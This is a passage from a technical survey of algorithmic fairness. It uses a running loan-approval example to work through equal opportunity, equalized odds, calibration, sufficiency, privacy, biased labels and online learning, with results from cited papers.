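The lender can pass this test with equal false negative rates. Earlier, it equalised them at 50% by lending to only 62.5% of A's high scorers. To get the same decisions from calibrated scores, a scoring agency could combine the other 188 or so high scorers with 40 of A's low scorers and give them all a score of 0.69. About 69% of them would repay, so the score is calibrated, and a bank with a cut-off of 0.7 would refuse them. The mean squared error in group A rises only from 0.16 to 0.17, compared with 0.25 under the method of Pleiss and colleagues. The generalised false negative rates remain unequal, but the share of repayers who score above the cut-off is now the same in both groups.

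Equalized odds is harder to combine with calibration, and whether it is possible depends on the cut-off. With A's scores, the lender can accept repayers at most four times as often as defaulters. Equalized odds requires the same ratio for B, where the odds of repayment are only 0.47, so the odds among B's accepted applicants are at most 4 × 0.47 = 1.88, a repayment rate of 65.3%. A lender that breaks even at 0.5 would accept those applicants, but one that breaks even at 0.7 would not, and its only solution is to refuse everybody. More informative features raise the achievable ratio, which makes the combination possible more often.

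Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm first finds the error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss among those that pass the test. It then reassigns scores, partly at random, to produce those rates while preserving calibration and changing the scores as little as possible. On COMPAS, with a cut-off of 0.54, it removed the difference in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. This is consistent with the failure that Pleiss and colleagues reported, because they required equal average scores, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar required equal shares of people above a cut-off.

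They also simulated a lender with data from a large US household survey. The task was to predict whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later, using more than 1,800 features. The groups were people with and without education beyond secondary school. A default cost the lender ten times as much as a missed good loan, so its cut-off was about 0.9. The table lists the more educated group first.

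| | False negative rates | False positive rates | Lender's loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 20.5%, 33.9% | 34.1%, 25.5% | 0.517 | 0.072 |
| Calibrated score with equal FNR | 27.3%, 27.3% | 29.9%, 33.9% | 0.532 | 0.073 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive features | 39.7%, 48.2% | 20.2%, 23.0% | 0.591 | 0.077 |

Equalising the false negative rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Adding calibration did not increase the loss further, because the decisions were the same as under Hardt and colleagues' method. Removing sensitive features, a common precaution, was worse for creditworthy people in both groups and for the lender.

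The approach assumes that the decision-maker sees only the revised scores. A bank that also had the original scores would know that most people with a revised score of 0.69 had an 80% chance of repaying, and it would want to lend to them. The method therefore suits an outside agency that supplies the revised scores, or an institution willing to commit to using only them. The agency must also know the cut-off, because a bank that broke even at 0.6 would accept everyone who scored 0.69 and make the false negative rates unequal again. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a version that assigns no scores within a range of possible cut-offs, but it is less accurate and feasible less often.

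### Tolerating small differences

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorems matter less in practice because few practitioners insist on exact equality. Using a grid with steps of one percentage point, they counted how many combinations of false negative rate, false positive rate and PPV remain possible when each measure may differ between groups by at most 0, 2, 5 or 10 points.

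With no tolerance, solutions existed only where the base rates were equal. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of solutions rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions for base rates up to 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%.

The lender can meet all three conditions at this tolerance, even though the base rates of groups A and B differ by 18 points. It could accept 63% of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers and 2% of B's low scorers. For A and B respectively, the false negative rates would be 49.6% and 49.0%, the false positive rates 12.6% and 7.8%, and the PPVs 80% and 75.6%.

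This can be reconciled with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that small tolerances help little, because equal PPVs are a much weaker requirement than calibration, as PPV leaves out the people who are refused. Under the lender's new rule, 36% of the people refused in A would have repaid, compared with 20% in B. The new rule meets more criteria, but it refuses half of all repayers in A, up from a fifth.

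Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real datasets, with 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute. For each combination, they used a solver to select a fixed number of people while keeping all three gaps small and the PPV no higher than 70%. Only three combinations had no solution, however many people were selected. One was a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils were 27.0% and 8.6%. A US commuting task with a similar spread in base rates between racial groups had solutions, probably because the rates were closer to 50%.

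These are weak existence results, because the solver had everyone's true label and could choose exactly the mix of correct and mistaken selections it needed. A real model has to find such a mix from people's features, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to train such a model.

They also found that solutions are easier to find when an institution can select only a few people, and they attribute this to higher PPVs. Another reason is that when few people are selected, the gaps between groups can fall within a tolerance set in percentage points even if the relative difference is large. If the lender could fund only 100 loans and drew lots among its 700 high scorers, it would accept 11.4% of A's repayers and 7.1% of B's. All three gaps would be below 5 points without any correction, but a repayer in A would still be 1.6 times as likely to get a loan as one in B, just as under the original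 rule.

### When people respond to the rule

All these methods treat base rates as given. If people respond to the rule, a different rule may be best.

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models a court that wants to minimise crime. People weigh the rewards of a crime against the penalty and their alternatives, such as legal work. These alternatives differ between groups. The court then sees noisy evidence about each person, which in the basic model depends on what the person did and not on their group. The paper shows that the court deters the most crime by demanding equally strong evidence against everyone, which gives both groups the same false positive and false negative rates.

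Deterrence depends on how much committing a crime raises a person's chance of punishment. That increase is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Since the evidence works the same way in both groups, the same standard of evidence maximises this increase in both. A court that wanted only to classify people accurately would also consider each group's crime rate, and so convict members of the higher-crime group on weaker evidence. But individuals cannot change their group's crime rate, so using it weakens their incentive to obey the law.

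The lending example could have arisen in a similar way. Being a repayer instead of a defaulter raises a person's chance of a loan by 60 percentage points in group A (from 20% to 80%) but by 44 in group B (from 5.9% to 50%). Both pairs of rates could lie on a single ROC curve. They would if the lender had the same kind of evidence about everyone but required stronger evidence from group B because fewer of its members repay. A lender that wanted to encourage repayment would then have a reason to apply the same standard to both groups.

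Jung and colleagues give a reason to prefer equal error rates to equal PPVs, but they don't show how to have both. Crime rates in their model generally still differ between groups, so PPVs do too. Their result also needs further conditions if the evidence is better for one group. For example, with perfect evidence about one group and noisy evidence about the other, the best rule makes errors only in the second group.

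*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* allows the quality of evidence to differ and obtains both kinds of equality by adjusting the stakes, as described earlier. It also establishes when the stakes have to differ between groups. In its model, a person complies if

cost of complying ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR).

If complying costs more throughout one group, that group will always have a lower base rate when the stakes are equal. Suppose keeping up payments costs each member of B $100 more than a counterpart in A. The lender's equalized-odds rule has a TPR of 54.1% and an FPR of 13.5%, a difference of 0.406. For the two groups to have equal base rates, a loan would have to be worth about $100 / 0.406 = $246 more to members of B. This difference in treatment has to be larger when decisions are less accurate.

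Equal stakes for both groups can be enough to equalise the base rates if neither group has higher compliance costs across the whole distribution. The same share of each group then has costs below some threshold, and the institution can set the stakes so that exactly those people comply. If the threshold is positive, the rule encourages compliance in both groups. If it is negative, the rule works only by discouraging people who would have complied anyway, which few lenders or courts would want to do.

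Both models assume that people know the rule and can still change their behaviour. This assumption may hold for tax compliance or an ongoing loan, but it does not hold for a medical diagnosis or a past conviction.

### Equal predictive values instead

An institution may care more about what its decisions mean than about their error rates. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) shows how to make the most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency. For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency means that the rate of positive labels among accepted people (the PPV) is the same in every group, and so is the rate among refused people (the false omission rate, or FOR).

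As with equal PPVs, applying one threshold to calibrated scores does not guarantee sufficiency. Benger and Ligett work out every pair of PPV and FOR that each group's scores can produce. For a given acceptance rate, accepting the highest scorers gives the best pair, and mixing in random decisions gives worse ones. Among the pairs that both groups can achieve, their algorithm looks for the one with the fewest errors. The solution usually uses a plain threshold in one group and some random decisions in the other.

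Accuracy fell only slightly in their tests. On credit scores, thresholds of one half gave PPVs of 91% for white Americans and 79% for black Americans, and FORs of 20% and 13%. Equalising the PPVs at 91% and the FORs at 23% lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 65.6% on COMPAS and from 81.9% to 81.7% on Californian income data. The scores in the income test were only approximately calibrated, so average gaps of about half a percentage point remained.

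The error rates then follow from the base rates. If the groups share the same PPV and FOR, the opportunity difference is

[PPV × FOR / (PPV − FOR)] × (1 / B's base rate − 1 / A's base rate).

The lender's original rule satisfies sufficiency, with a PPV of 80% and an FOR of 20% in both groups. The formula gives 0.267 × (3.125 − 2) = 0.30, the same 30-point gap in false negative rates as before. If the base rates differ, the gap is zero only when the FOR is zero, so the lender would have to never refuse anyone who would repay. Sufficiency therefore rules out equal opportunity in almost every real case, even if false positive rates can differ.

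Among the rules that satisfy sufficiency, Benger and Ligett choose the one closest to equalized odds. They measure distance by how far each group's error rates are from the overall rates, averaged over everyone. On the credit scores, the smallest achievable distance was 7.0 points, compared with 9.9 for the lender's original rule. On COMPAS, it was 14.6 points. Choosing these rules over the most accurate ones lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

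## How much accuracy equal opportunity costs

Equal opportunity does not reduce accuracy if applicants' features determine whether they will repay, because the most accurate classifier then makes no mistakes and its false negative rate is zero in every group. In practice, features seldom determine the outcome. The lender's scores of 0.8 and 0.2 leave some doubt about every applicant, and closing its 30-point gap lowered accuracy from 80% to 74.4%.

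Even under uncertainty, equal opportunity does not always reduce accuracy. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) work out when the best classifier meets equal opportunity for every relative weighting of false positives and false negatives. Suppose a lender knows only applicants' incomes, which follow one bell curve among a group's repayers and another among its defaulters. For the best classifier to meet equal opportunity at every weighting, the two groups must have the same base rate, the same distance between the centres of their two curves (measured in standard deviations of the repayers' curve), and the same ratio between the curves' widths.

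The groups' incomes can still be very different. In one group, repayers might earn $60,000 on average and defaulters $40,000, both with a standard deviation of $10,000. In the other, the averages might be $40,000 and $30,000, both with a standard deviation of $5,000. If half of each group would repay, the most accurate cut-offs are $50,000 and $35,000, and a lender using them would refuse about 16% of the repayers in each group. In the lending example, the base rates are 50% and 32%, so these conditions don't hold.

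### The most accurate classifier under the constraint

When the criterion does cost accuracy, the cheapest way to meet it is to find the people whose decisions can change with the least loss. If an applicant has a true chance s of repaying, accepting them is correct with probability s and refusing them is correct with probability 1 − s. Switching the decision therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2s − 1, up or down. It also changes the group's true positive rate (TPR), by an amount that depends on how many repayers the group has. Dividing one effect by the other gives a price:

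accuracy lost per point of TPR = m × |2 − 1/s|,

where m is the group's repayers as a share of all applicants.

For the lender, m is 0.25 for group A and 0.16 for group B. Refusing people in A who score 0.8 reduces accuracy by 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 points for each point it lowers A's TPR. Accepting people in B who score 0.2 reduces accuracy by 0.16 × 3 = 0.48 points for each point it raises B's TPR. Closing the whole gap reduces accuracy by 5.6 points the first way and 14.4 the second, so cutting loans to A was the more accurate option.

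The most accurate classifier under the constraint pays the same price, λ, at the margin in both groups. If A is the group with the higher TPR, solving for s gives two thresholds:

- accept members of A if s ≥ 1 / (2 − λ/m of A)
- accept members of B if s ≥ 1 / (2 + λ/m of B).

At λ = 0, both thresholds are 0.5, which gives the Bayes classifier. Raising λ makes the rule stricter for A and more lenient for B until the gap closes. The lender needs λ = 0.1875, which puts A's threshold at exactly 0.8 and B's at 0.315. A's high scorers are then right at the threshold, so the lender chooses among them at random. Nobody in B scores between 0.315 and 0.5, so no decision in B changes.

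Sakata and Fukuchi describe the solution as a separate threshold for each group, assuming scores are fine-grained enough to make randomized decisions unnecessary. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) adds that the Bayes classifier remains the best choice if its gap is already within the permitted tolerance.

The formulas also limit how low B's threshold can go. When λ reaches 0.25, A's threshold is 1 and the lender refuses practically everyone in A, so λ never needs to go higher. B's threshold therefore never falls below 1 / (2 + 0.25/0.16) = 0.28. Accepting B applicants who score below 0.28 needs a justification other than accuracy.

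### Data for which only trivial classifiers qualify

Requiring equal opportunity can reduce accuracy so much that using a model has no benefit. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) show this in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* by plotting every possible classifier's opportunity difference against its error rate.

If the features take finitely many values, the achievable pairs of error rate and false negative rate gap form a convex polygon. It is convex because a lender can choose between two classifiers at random for each applicant, which gives any point on the line segment between their two points. The corners correspond to classifiers that make no random decisions. The polygon is symmetric about the point with 50% error and no gap, because reversing every decision turns an error rate of 20% into 80% and a gap of 30 percentage points into −30.

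Classifiers that meet equal opportunity lie on the horizontal axis. For the lender, error rates along that part of the polygon range from 25.6% to 74.4%. Refusing everyone, the better of the two constant rules, has an error rate of 41%, so under the constraint the lender's model can still be much more accurate than a constant rule.

In another example from Pinzón and colleagues, the model becomes worthless. The table restates the example using 800 loan applicants in two new groups, C and D, with one feature that is either low or high.

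| | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, low | 300 | 45% | 135 |
| C, high | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| D, low | 200 | 75% | 150 |
| D, high | 200 | 80% | 160 |

The Bayes classifier refuses the 300 applicants in C with the low feature and accepts everyone else. It makes 165 + 75 + 150 + 160 = 550 correct decisions, an accuracy of 68.75%. But it accepts all of D's repayers and only 75 of C's 210, a gap of 64 percentage points in false negative rates. Accepting everyone closes the gap but lowers accuracy to 65%, because only the decisions about the 520 repayers are correct.

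No other rule that meets equal opportunity does better. Suppose the lender starts by accepting everyone, then lowers both groups' TPRs by one point.

- In C, one point is 2.1 repayers. The lender refuses 4.67 people who have a 45% chance of repaying. This corrects 2.57 decisions and spoils 2.10, a gain of 0.47.
- In D, one point is 3.1 repayers. The lender refuses 4.13 people who have a 75% chance of repaying. This corrects 1.03 decisions and spoils 3.10, a loss of 2.07.

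The lender loses 1.6 correct decisions overall. Further cuts would reduce accuracy more, because refusing applicants with better chances of repaying would lose even more correct decisions per point. If the lender kept the Bayes classifier's decisions in C and cut loans in D to match, accuracy would fall to 51.6%.

Pinzón and colleagues prove that data of this kind exist for any set of features with at least two possible values besides group membership. Their recipe divides C into people whose chance of repaying is q₁, below one half, and people whose chance is above one half. Everyone in D has a chance q₃, also above one half. Accepting everyone is then the most accurate rule that meets equal opportunity if it beats refusing everyone and two further conditions hold:

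1. q₁ + q₃ is at least 1.
2. C has fewer repayers than q₁ times the number of people in D.

The same comparison of accuracy gains and losses explains why. Lowering C's TPR gains accuracy in proportion to (repayers in C) × (1/q₁ − 2), which by the second condition is less than (people in D) × (1 − 2q₁). Lowering D's TPR by the same amount loses accuracy, on the same scale, in proportion to (people in D) × (2q₃ − 1), which by the first condition is at least (people in D) × (1 − 2q₁), so the loss exceeds the gain. In one instance that Pinzón and colleagues generated, the Bayes classifier is about 87% accurate, and no classifier that meets equal opportunity exceeds about 81%, the accuracy of accepting everyone.

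In these examples, everyone with a less than even chance of repaying belongs to the same group. The lender can't refuse them without also refusing good prospects in the other group. Pinzón and colleagues prove that a classifier can meet equal opportunity and beat every constant rule if each group contains some people whose chance of repaying is above one half and some whose chance is below. If refusing everyone is the better constant rule, the lender can improve on it by accepting a few people above one half in each group, in numbers that keep the TPRs equal. If accepting everyone is better, it can refuse a few people below one half in each group, again keeping the TPRs equal.

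The original lending example passes this test, since both groups have high and low scorers. Real data with many features will often pass too, so equal opportunity probably rarely makes the best allowed rule no more accurate than a constant one. But passing guarantees only some improvement, which may be tiny. If ten of D's applicants had a 40% chance of repaying instead of 75%, the data would pass, but the best rule that met equal opportunity would be only 0.3 points more accurate than accepting everyone.

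Pinzón and colleagues leave open whether the conflict arises only when the data are unfair in some sense. If so, the loss of accuracy would be a weaker objection to equal opportunity, since the lost accuracy would have come from reproducing that unfairness.

### Adding a privacy guarantee

A privacy guarantee can have the same effect on any data. A learning algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, e^ε. An observer who sees the finished classifier then learns little about any individual in the training data. According to *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021), *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) showed that no classifier can satisfy both this form of privacy and equal opportunity while being more accurate than a constant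 classifier.

The reason is that under strict privacy, changing one record can't make a possible classifier impossible. Changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so a classifier that a learner might produce from one dataset is one it might produce from any of the others. A learner that always guarantees equal opportunity can therefore produce only classifiers that would meet the criterion on every dataset. Only constant classifiers do, because any other classifier fails on some dataset, such as one in which it accepts all the repayers in one group and refuses all those in the other.

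In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal also proves an impossibility theorem for private and fair learning. According to Pinzón and colleagues, Agarwal points out an apparent error in the earlier proof, shows that the conclusion is still correct, and extends it to approximate equal opportunity.

The theorem does not apply to a slightly weaker privacy guarantee, which allows a small probability, δ, that the usual limit fails, so a learner can rule out some classifiers on some datasets. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine this kind of privacy with approximate equalized odds. One is a private version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing and needs to know each applicant's group when deciding. Jagielski and colleagues found that privacy, fairness and accuracy still trade off against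 each other, but less severely if the classifier may use group membership. For most lenders, the impossibility result is a reason to choose the weaker guarantee rather than give up privacy or fairness.

### When the training labels are biased

The constraint can also raise accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a learner whose training data misrepresent one group. They assume that the two groups have the same true base rate and are equally easy to predict.

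Suppose A and B each have 1,000 applicants and both are like group A in the original example. In each group, 400 of the 500 promising applicants would repay, as would 100 of the 500 unpromising ones. The best rule accepts the promising applicants in both groups and is 80% accurate. Now suppose the records wrongly list 40% of B's repayers as defaulters. Only 240 of B's 500 promising applicants then appear to have repaid, so a model trained on the records rejects everyone in B.

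Equal opportunity prevents this, because a learner that refuses everyone in B would also have to refuse everyone in A, where the records show that most promising applicants repay. The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity. It accepts 400 of A's 500 recorded repayers and 240 of B's 300, which is 80% in each group. The percentages match because the false records affect promising and unpromising repayers at the same rate.

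| | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity | 74% | 80% |

Someone who evaluated both classifiers on the biased records would conclude that fairness had lowered accuracy by one point, when it had actually raised it by 15 points.

Blum and Stangl also consider data that is missing some of B's repayers. The table shows which methods recover the best rule in each case, given enough data.

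| Method | Repayers missing | Repayers mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
| Equalized odds | Yes, within limits | No | No |
| Giving B's recorded repayers more weight | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails on mislabelled data because the best rule appears to violate it when judged by the recorded labels. In the example, the rule accepts 100 of A's 500 recorded defaulters (20%) but 260 of B's 700 (37%), many of whom actually repaid. Reweighting can fail when several biases offset each other. If the data also omit many of B's defaulters, B's recorded repayment rate can match A's, and reweighting then makes no correction even though many labels are wrong.

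Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity in all these cases. They are right when data are missing, because that changes the share of recorded applicants who are promising. Their argument fails when labels are merely wrong, because the best rule still accepts half of each group.

The limits on equal opportunity ensure that the best rule looks better on the biased data than refusing everyone or accepting everyone. If B is a share r of the population, e is the error rate of the best rule, k is the share of B's repayers who remain in the data, and v is the share of those whom the records mislabel, the first limit is

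(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e) × k × (1 − 2v) − e] > 0.

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.28, so the method works. Recovery is easier when group B is smaller, because A's reliable data have more influence. If B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule's error rate is below one third, equal opportunity recovers that rule however strong the biases are, as long as they leave some recorded repayers in B.

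*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data and types of classifier. The extension requires that the most accurate classifier be robust and be fair on the true data, and that the biases again stay within certain limits.

The result depends largely on the requirement that the best classifier be fair. If base rates really differ, as they do in the original lending example, the best classifier usually violates equal opportunity, and the constraint forces the lender to use a less accurate one. The constraint may improve accuracy if the base rates only look different because of errors in the records. A lender can't tell which is true from the recorded labels alone, and needs outside evidence about how people produced them.

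### What the constraint cost in four public programmes

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured how much accuracy is lost to equal opportunity in programmes that can help only a limited number of people. A positive label means someone needs help, so a false negative is a person in need whom the programme misses. Three of the four cases came from work with governments, and the fourth used public data from the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

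| Setting | Who or what gets help | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people with past mental health needs who risk returning to jail | White and non-white people |
| San Jose, California | Rental buildings at risk of serious safety violations | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
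| DonorsChoose | 1,000 school funding requests at risk of failing | Schools with more and less poverty |

For each setting, Rodolfa and colleagues trained many ordinary models on past data. They used the next period's data to choose a model and to decide how many people to select from each group to equalise the TPRs. They then retrained the model and tested it on a later period, as a real programme would have to. Accuracy here means precision, the share of selected people who really needed help. When the number of places is fixed, precision also determines how many people in need the programme reaches and how many of its decisions are correct.

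Before adjustment, the Kansas models reached white people in need about 1.5 times as often as non-white people in need, and the largest gap in El Salvador was 250%. Adjusting the group thresholds greatly reduced the gaps. Average precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting, and none of these changes was statistically significant. For a single test period in Kansas, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points across all the models.

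A more complicated method, which chose the best model for each group separately, did no better. It was worse at closing the gap for Hispanic people, who made up 11% of the Kansas data, probably because the small sample made some models look better than they were. When Rodolfa and colleagues resampled the data to raise that share above 20%, the method became competitive.

The tight limit on places may explain much of this result. In the earlier case with only 100 loans, drawing lots among the lender's high scorers would give about 71 to A and 29 to B. Changing the split to 61 and 39 equalises the TPRs at just under 10%, and 80% of borrowers still repay. Equalising the TPRs doesn't reduce precision up to 512 loans, because every applicant who loses a loan is replaced by someone with the same score of 0.8. Beyond that, B has no high scorers left, and equalising the TPRs starts to reduce precision.

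Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. When a programme has few places, many people just above and just below the threshold are in need, so swapping them reduces accuracy only slightly. They expect a larger loss of accuracy when a programme has more places or when the features predict need much better in one group than in another. Their results therefore apply more to scarce benefits than to ordinary lending, where a bank can usually accept everyone who looks profitable.

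### Estimating the best possible trade-off

An experiment that tests only one fairness method can overstate how much accuracy is lost by requiring equal opportunity, because another method might lose less. In a 2024 ICLR paper, Cruz and Hardt reduced this problem by comparing many methods. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records each. As described earlier, adjusting the thresholds of one accurate model matched or beat every alternative they tested.

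Their main tests required equalized odds across four racial groups. When they included only white and black people, the most accurate model had a gap below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two of them, before any correction. The accuracy lost to fairness thus depends partly on how many groups a study compares. Some fairness methods produced more accurate models than ordinary training did, possibly because they used more computing power. Exponentiated gradient, for instance, took about ten times as long to train as the standard model it modified.

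The best method in a comparison may still fall short of the best possible one. In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (ICLR 2026), Chai, Lu and Wang try to calculate the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness for a given type of model, such as a particular neural network. They criticise earlier estimates that relied on randomly reversing a trained model's decisions, because adjusting thresholds as well gives better results. Real methods could therefore do better than those estimated limits.

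Chai and colleagues instead treat the TPR and the true negative rate of each group as four unknowns. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the four. For the original lender it is

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.50 + 0.34 × 0.94 = 80%.

A computer then searches for the four rates that give the highest accuracy within a permitted gap. Neither overall accuracy nor any group's accuracy may exceed what ordinary training achieves.

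The limit these conditions give can be very loose. For the lender, setting all four rates to 80% satisfies them and meets equalized odds with no loss of accuracy. But no rule based on the lender's scores can achieve those rates in group B, and the most accurate achievable rule that meets equalized odds is 73.2% accurate. The calculation restricts a model's accuracy but not which combinations of error rates it can reach, so a method that falls below this limit may still be efficient.

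*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the limit for equal opportunity directly from the best classifier's thresholds. The method requires only each person's group and "soft label" (the person's probability of a positive outcome), not the features or a trained classifier.

1. Use one part of the sample to estimate how many repayers each group has, and calculate both groups' thresholds for a chosen value of λ.
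2. Apply the thresholds to the rest of the sample. The probabilities give the expected error rate and the expected gap.
3. Raise λ if the gap is too large and lower it if the gap is smaller than necessary, halving the range of possible values each time.

Repeating this for different gaps traces the whole trade-off. The team tested it on artificial data with known probabilities, on images whose probabilities came from averaging people's labels, and on the Adult income data. Over five runs, the estimated minimum error under equal opportunity was consistently lower than the competing methods' errors and varied the least. Several of those methods had errors well above the minimum even when the fairness requirement was too loose to matter. Part of the accuracy that seems lost to fairness in such experiments is therefore lost because the method is imperfect.

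The estimate depends on accurate probabilities. For the Adult data, these came from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, so the calculated limit depends partly on how close that model's probabilities were to 0 or 1. If the lender's model had given its applicants scores of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the method would have estimated the minimum error without any constraint as 10%, half the true figure.

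### Three sources of disparity

In *No-Free-Fairness* (June 2026), Than looks for limits that apply to any task with a cost, including ranking and predicting quantities. Than attributes disparity to uncertainty in the task, limited data and the type of model, and measures it as a ratio of costs instead of a difference.

The first theorem concerns a group for which even the best rule has a positive average cost, u. Let R be the average cost for everyone else divided by the group's own average cost. The overall average cost is at least R × u if R is at most 1, and at least R × u × (1 − the group's share of the population) if R is greater than 1.

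Suppose two groups are the same size, and the lowest possible error rates are 30% in one and 10% in the other. The most accurate rule then has an overall error rate of 20%. Requiring equal error rates (R = 1) raises the overall rate to at least 30%. The theorem for model types has the same form, except that u is the lowest loss that the chosen type of model can achieve. A more flexible model, or one with better features, can therefore reduce the conflict.

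The first theorem adds little about equal opportunity. Than lists false negatives among the costs it covers, but a rule that accepts everyone has none, so the theorem sets no minimum above zero. Pinzón and colleagues' result is more informative here because it considers the false negative rate and overall accuracy together.

Than also argues that limited data create disparity even when a perfect classifier exists, and that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples, but its proofs support weaker claims. One proof shows that for every learning method, there is some population where the expected ratio is at least 1/4. A ratio of 1 means equal costs, so this bound does not rule out equality. The claim about exponentially many examples relies on a bound on overall error that applies to every learning method, with or without a fairness requirement. Learning is hard in that setting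 because the population can be anything.

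## Equal false negative rates for classifiers that are updated over time

When a lender repeatedly updates its classifier, each version may reject a different share of the applicants who would repay. The lender's "false negative rate" could then mean the rate for the current version or the rate over all decisions so far. One of these rates can be equal across groups while the other is not.

### Online learning and regret

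In online learning, cases arrive one at a time. In each round the lender decides on one applicant and uses the outcome to inform later decisions. Suppose it can follow either of two fixed rules, one based on income and one on credit history. It follows the rule that has made fewer mistakes so far, and uses the income rule when they are tied. Suppose also, for now, that it finds out whether each applicant would have repaid, even if it refused them.

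| Applicant | Would repay? | Income rule | History rule | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Accept | Refuse | Accept (income rule) |
| 2 | No | Accept | Refuse | Accept (income rule), a mistake |
| 3 | Yes | Refuse | Accept | Refuse (income rule), a mistake |
| 4 | Yes | Refuse | Accept | Accept (history rule) |
| 5 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse (history rule) |
| 6 | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept (history rule) |

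The lender makes two mistakes. The income rule alone would have made three, and the history rule alone would have made one. The lender's regret is its own mistakes minus those of the best fixed rule in hindsight, so here it is 2 − 1 = 1.

Some regret is hard to avoid, because nobody knows at the start which rule will do best. The usual goal is regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per applicant shrinks towards zero. Standard methods choose among the rules at random, favouring those that have done well. With d rules, their regret is at most of order √(T × log d), as Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) note in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*. Regret of √T would mean 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 decisions (1%), but 1,000 in a million (0.1%).

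### Fair at every round, or fair over the whole history

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, require every version the lender uses to be fair. If πₜ is the rule in use at round t, which may involve some chance, this per-round condition is

|FNR of A under πₜ − FNR of B under πₜ| ≤ γ, for every t.

The rates refer to the whole population that applicants come from, including people who have not applied yet. Since the lender can only estimate these rates, the definition allows a small probability, δ, that some version breaks the limit.

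Blum and colleagues instead add up the refusals over the whole history. For each group, they calculate

(sum of the chances of refusal that the group's repayers faced) / (number of the group's repayers who applied).

This cumulative condition requires the two groups' expected values to be within a set tolerance of each other. It applies only when the number of repayers in each group grows in proportion to T, so that a handful of cases can't determine the result.

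A classifier can satisfy one of the conditions without satisfying another, as the example of two lenders shows. Each lender uses one version of its classifier for the first half of the year and another for the second half.

| | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers applying in first half, A and B | 100, 100 | 100, 400 |
| FNR in first half, A and B | 0%, 100% | 50%, 50% |
| Repayers applying in second half, A and B | 100, 100 | 400, 100 |
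| FNR in second half, A and B | 100%, 0% | 20%, 20% |
| FNR over the year, A and B | 50%, 50% | 26%, 44% |

Lender 1 first accepts only applicants from group A, then only applicants from group B. It meets the cumulative condition exactly, although neither version of its classifier is close to fair. Lender 2's classifier always has equal false negative rates for the two groups, but most of group B's repayers applied before the classifier improved, so Lender 2 fails the cumulative condition by 18 percentage points.

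Lender 2's problem arises only when the mix of applicants changes. If applicants always come from the same population, a series of fair versions also produces a fair history, apart from chance variation. But a fair history doesn't guarantee that each version is fair, as Lender 1 shows. Lender 1 could meet both conditions by tossing a coin for each applicant to decide which of its two versions to use, since every repayer would then have a 50% chance of refusal.

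The cumulative condition lets a lender make up for early mistakes, but a repayer from B whom Lender 1 refuses in March gains nothing when Lender 1 accepts other people from B in September. Blum and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that a guarantee at every moment can make a learner too pessimistic. However, even the cumulative condition can conflict with low regret when applicants arrive in an arbitrary order.

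### Outcomes the lender never sees

The per-round condition is hard to check because real lenders don't learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid. Under the lending example's original rule, the lender sees 400 repayers in group A and 160 in group B. It accepted all of them, so its records show a true positive rate of 100% in both groups and no gap, while the real gap is 30 points. The same happens under any rule that accepts some repayers from each group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the opportunity difference among accepted people is always zero.

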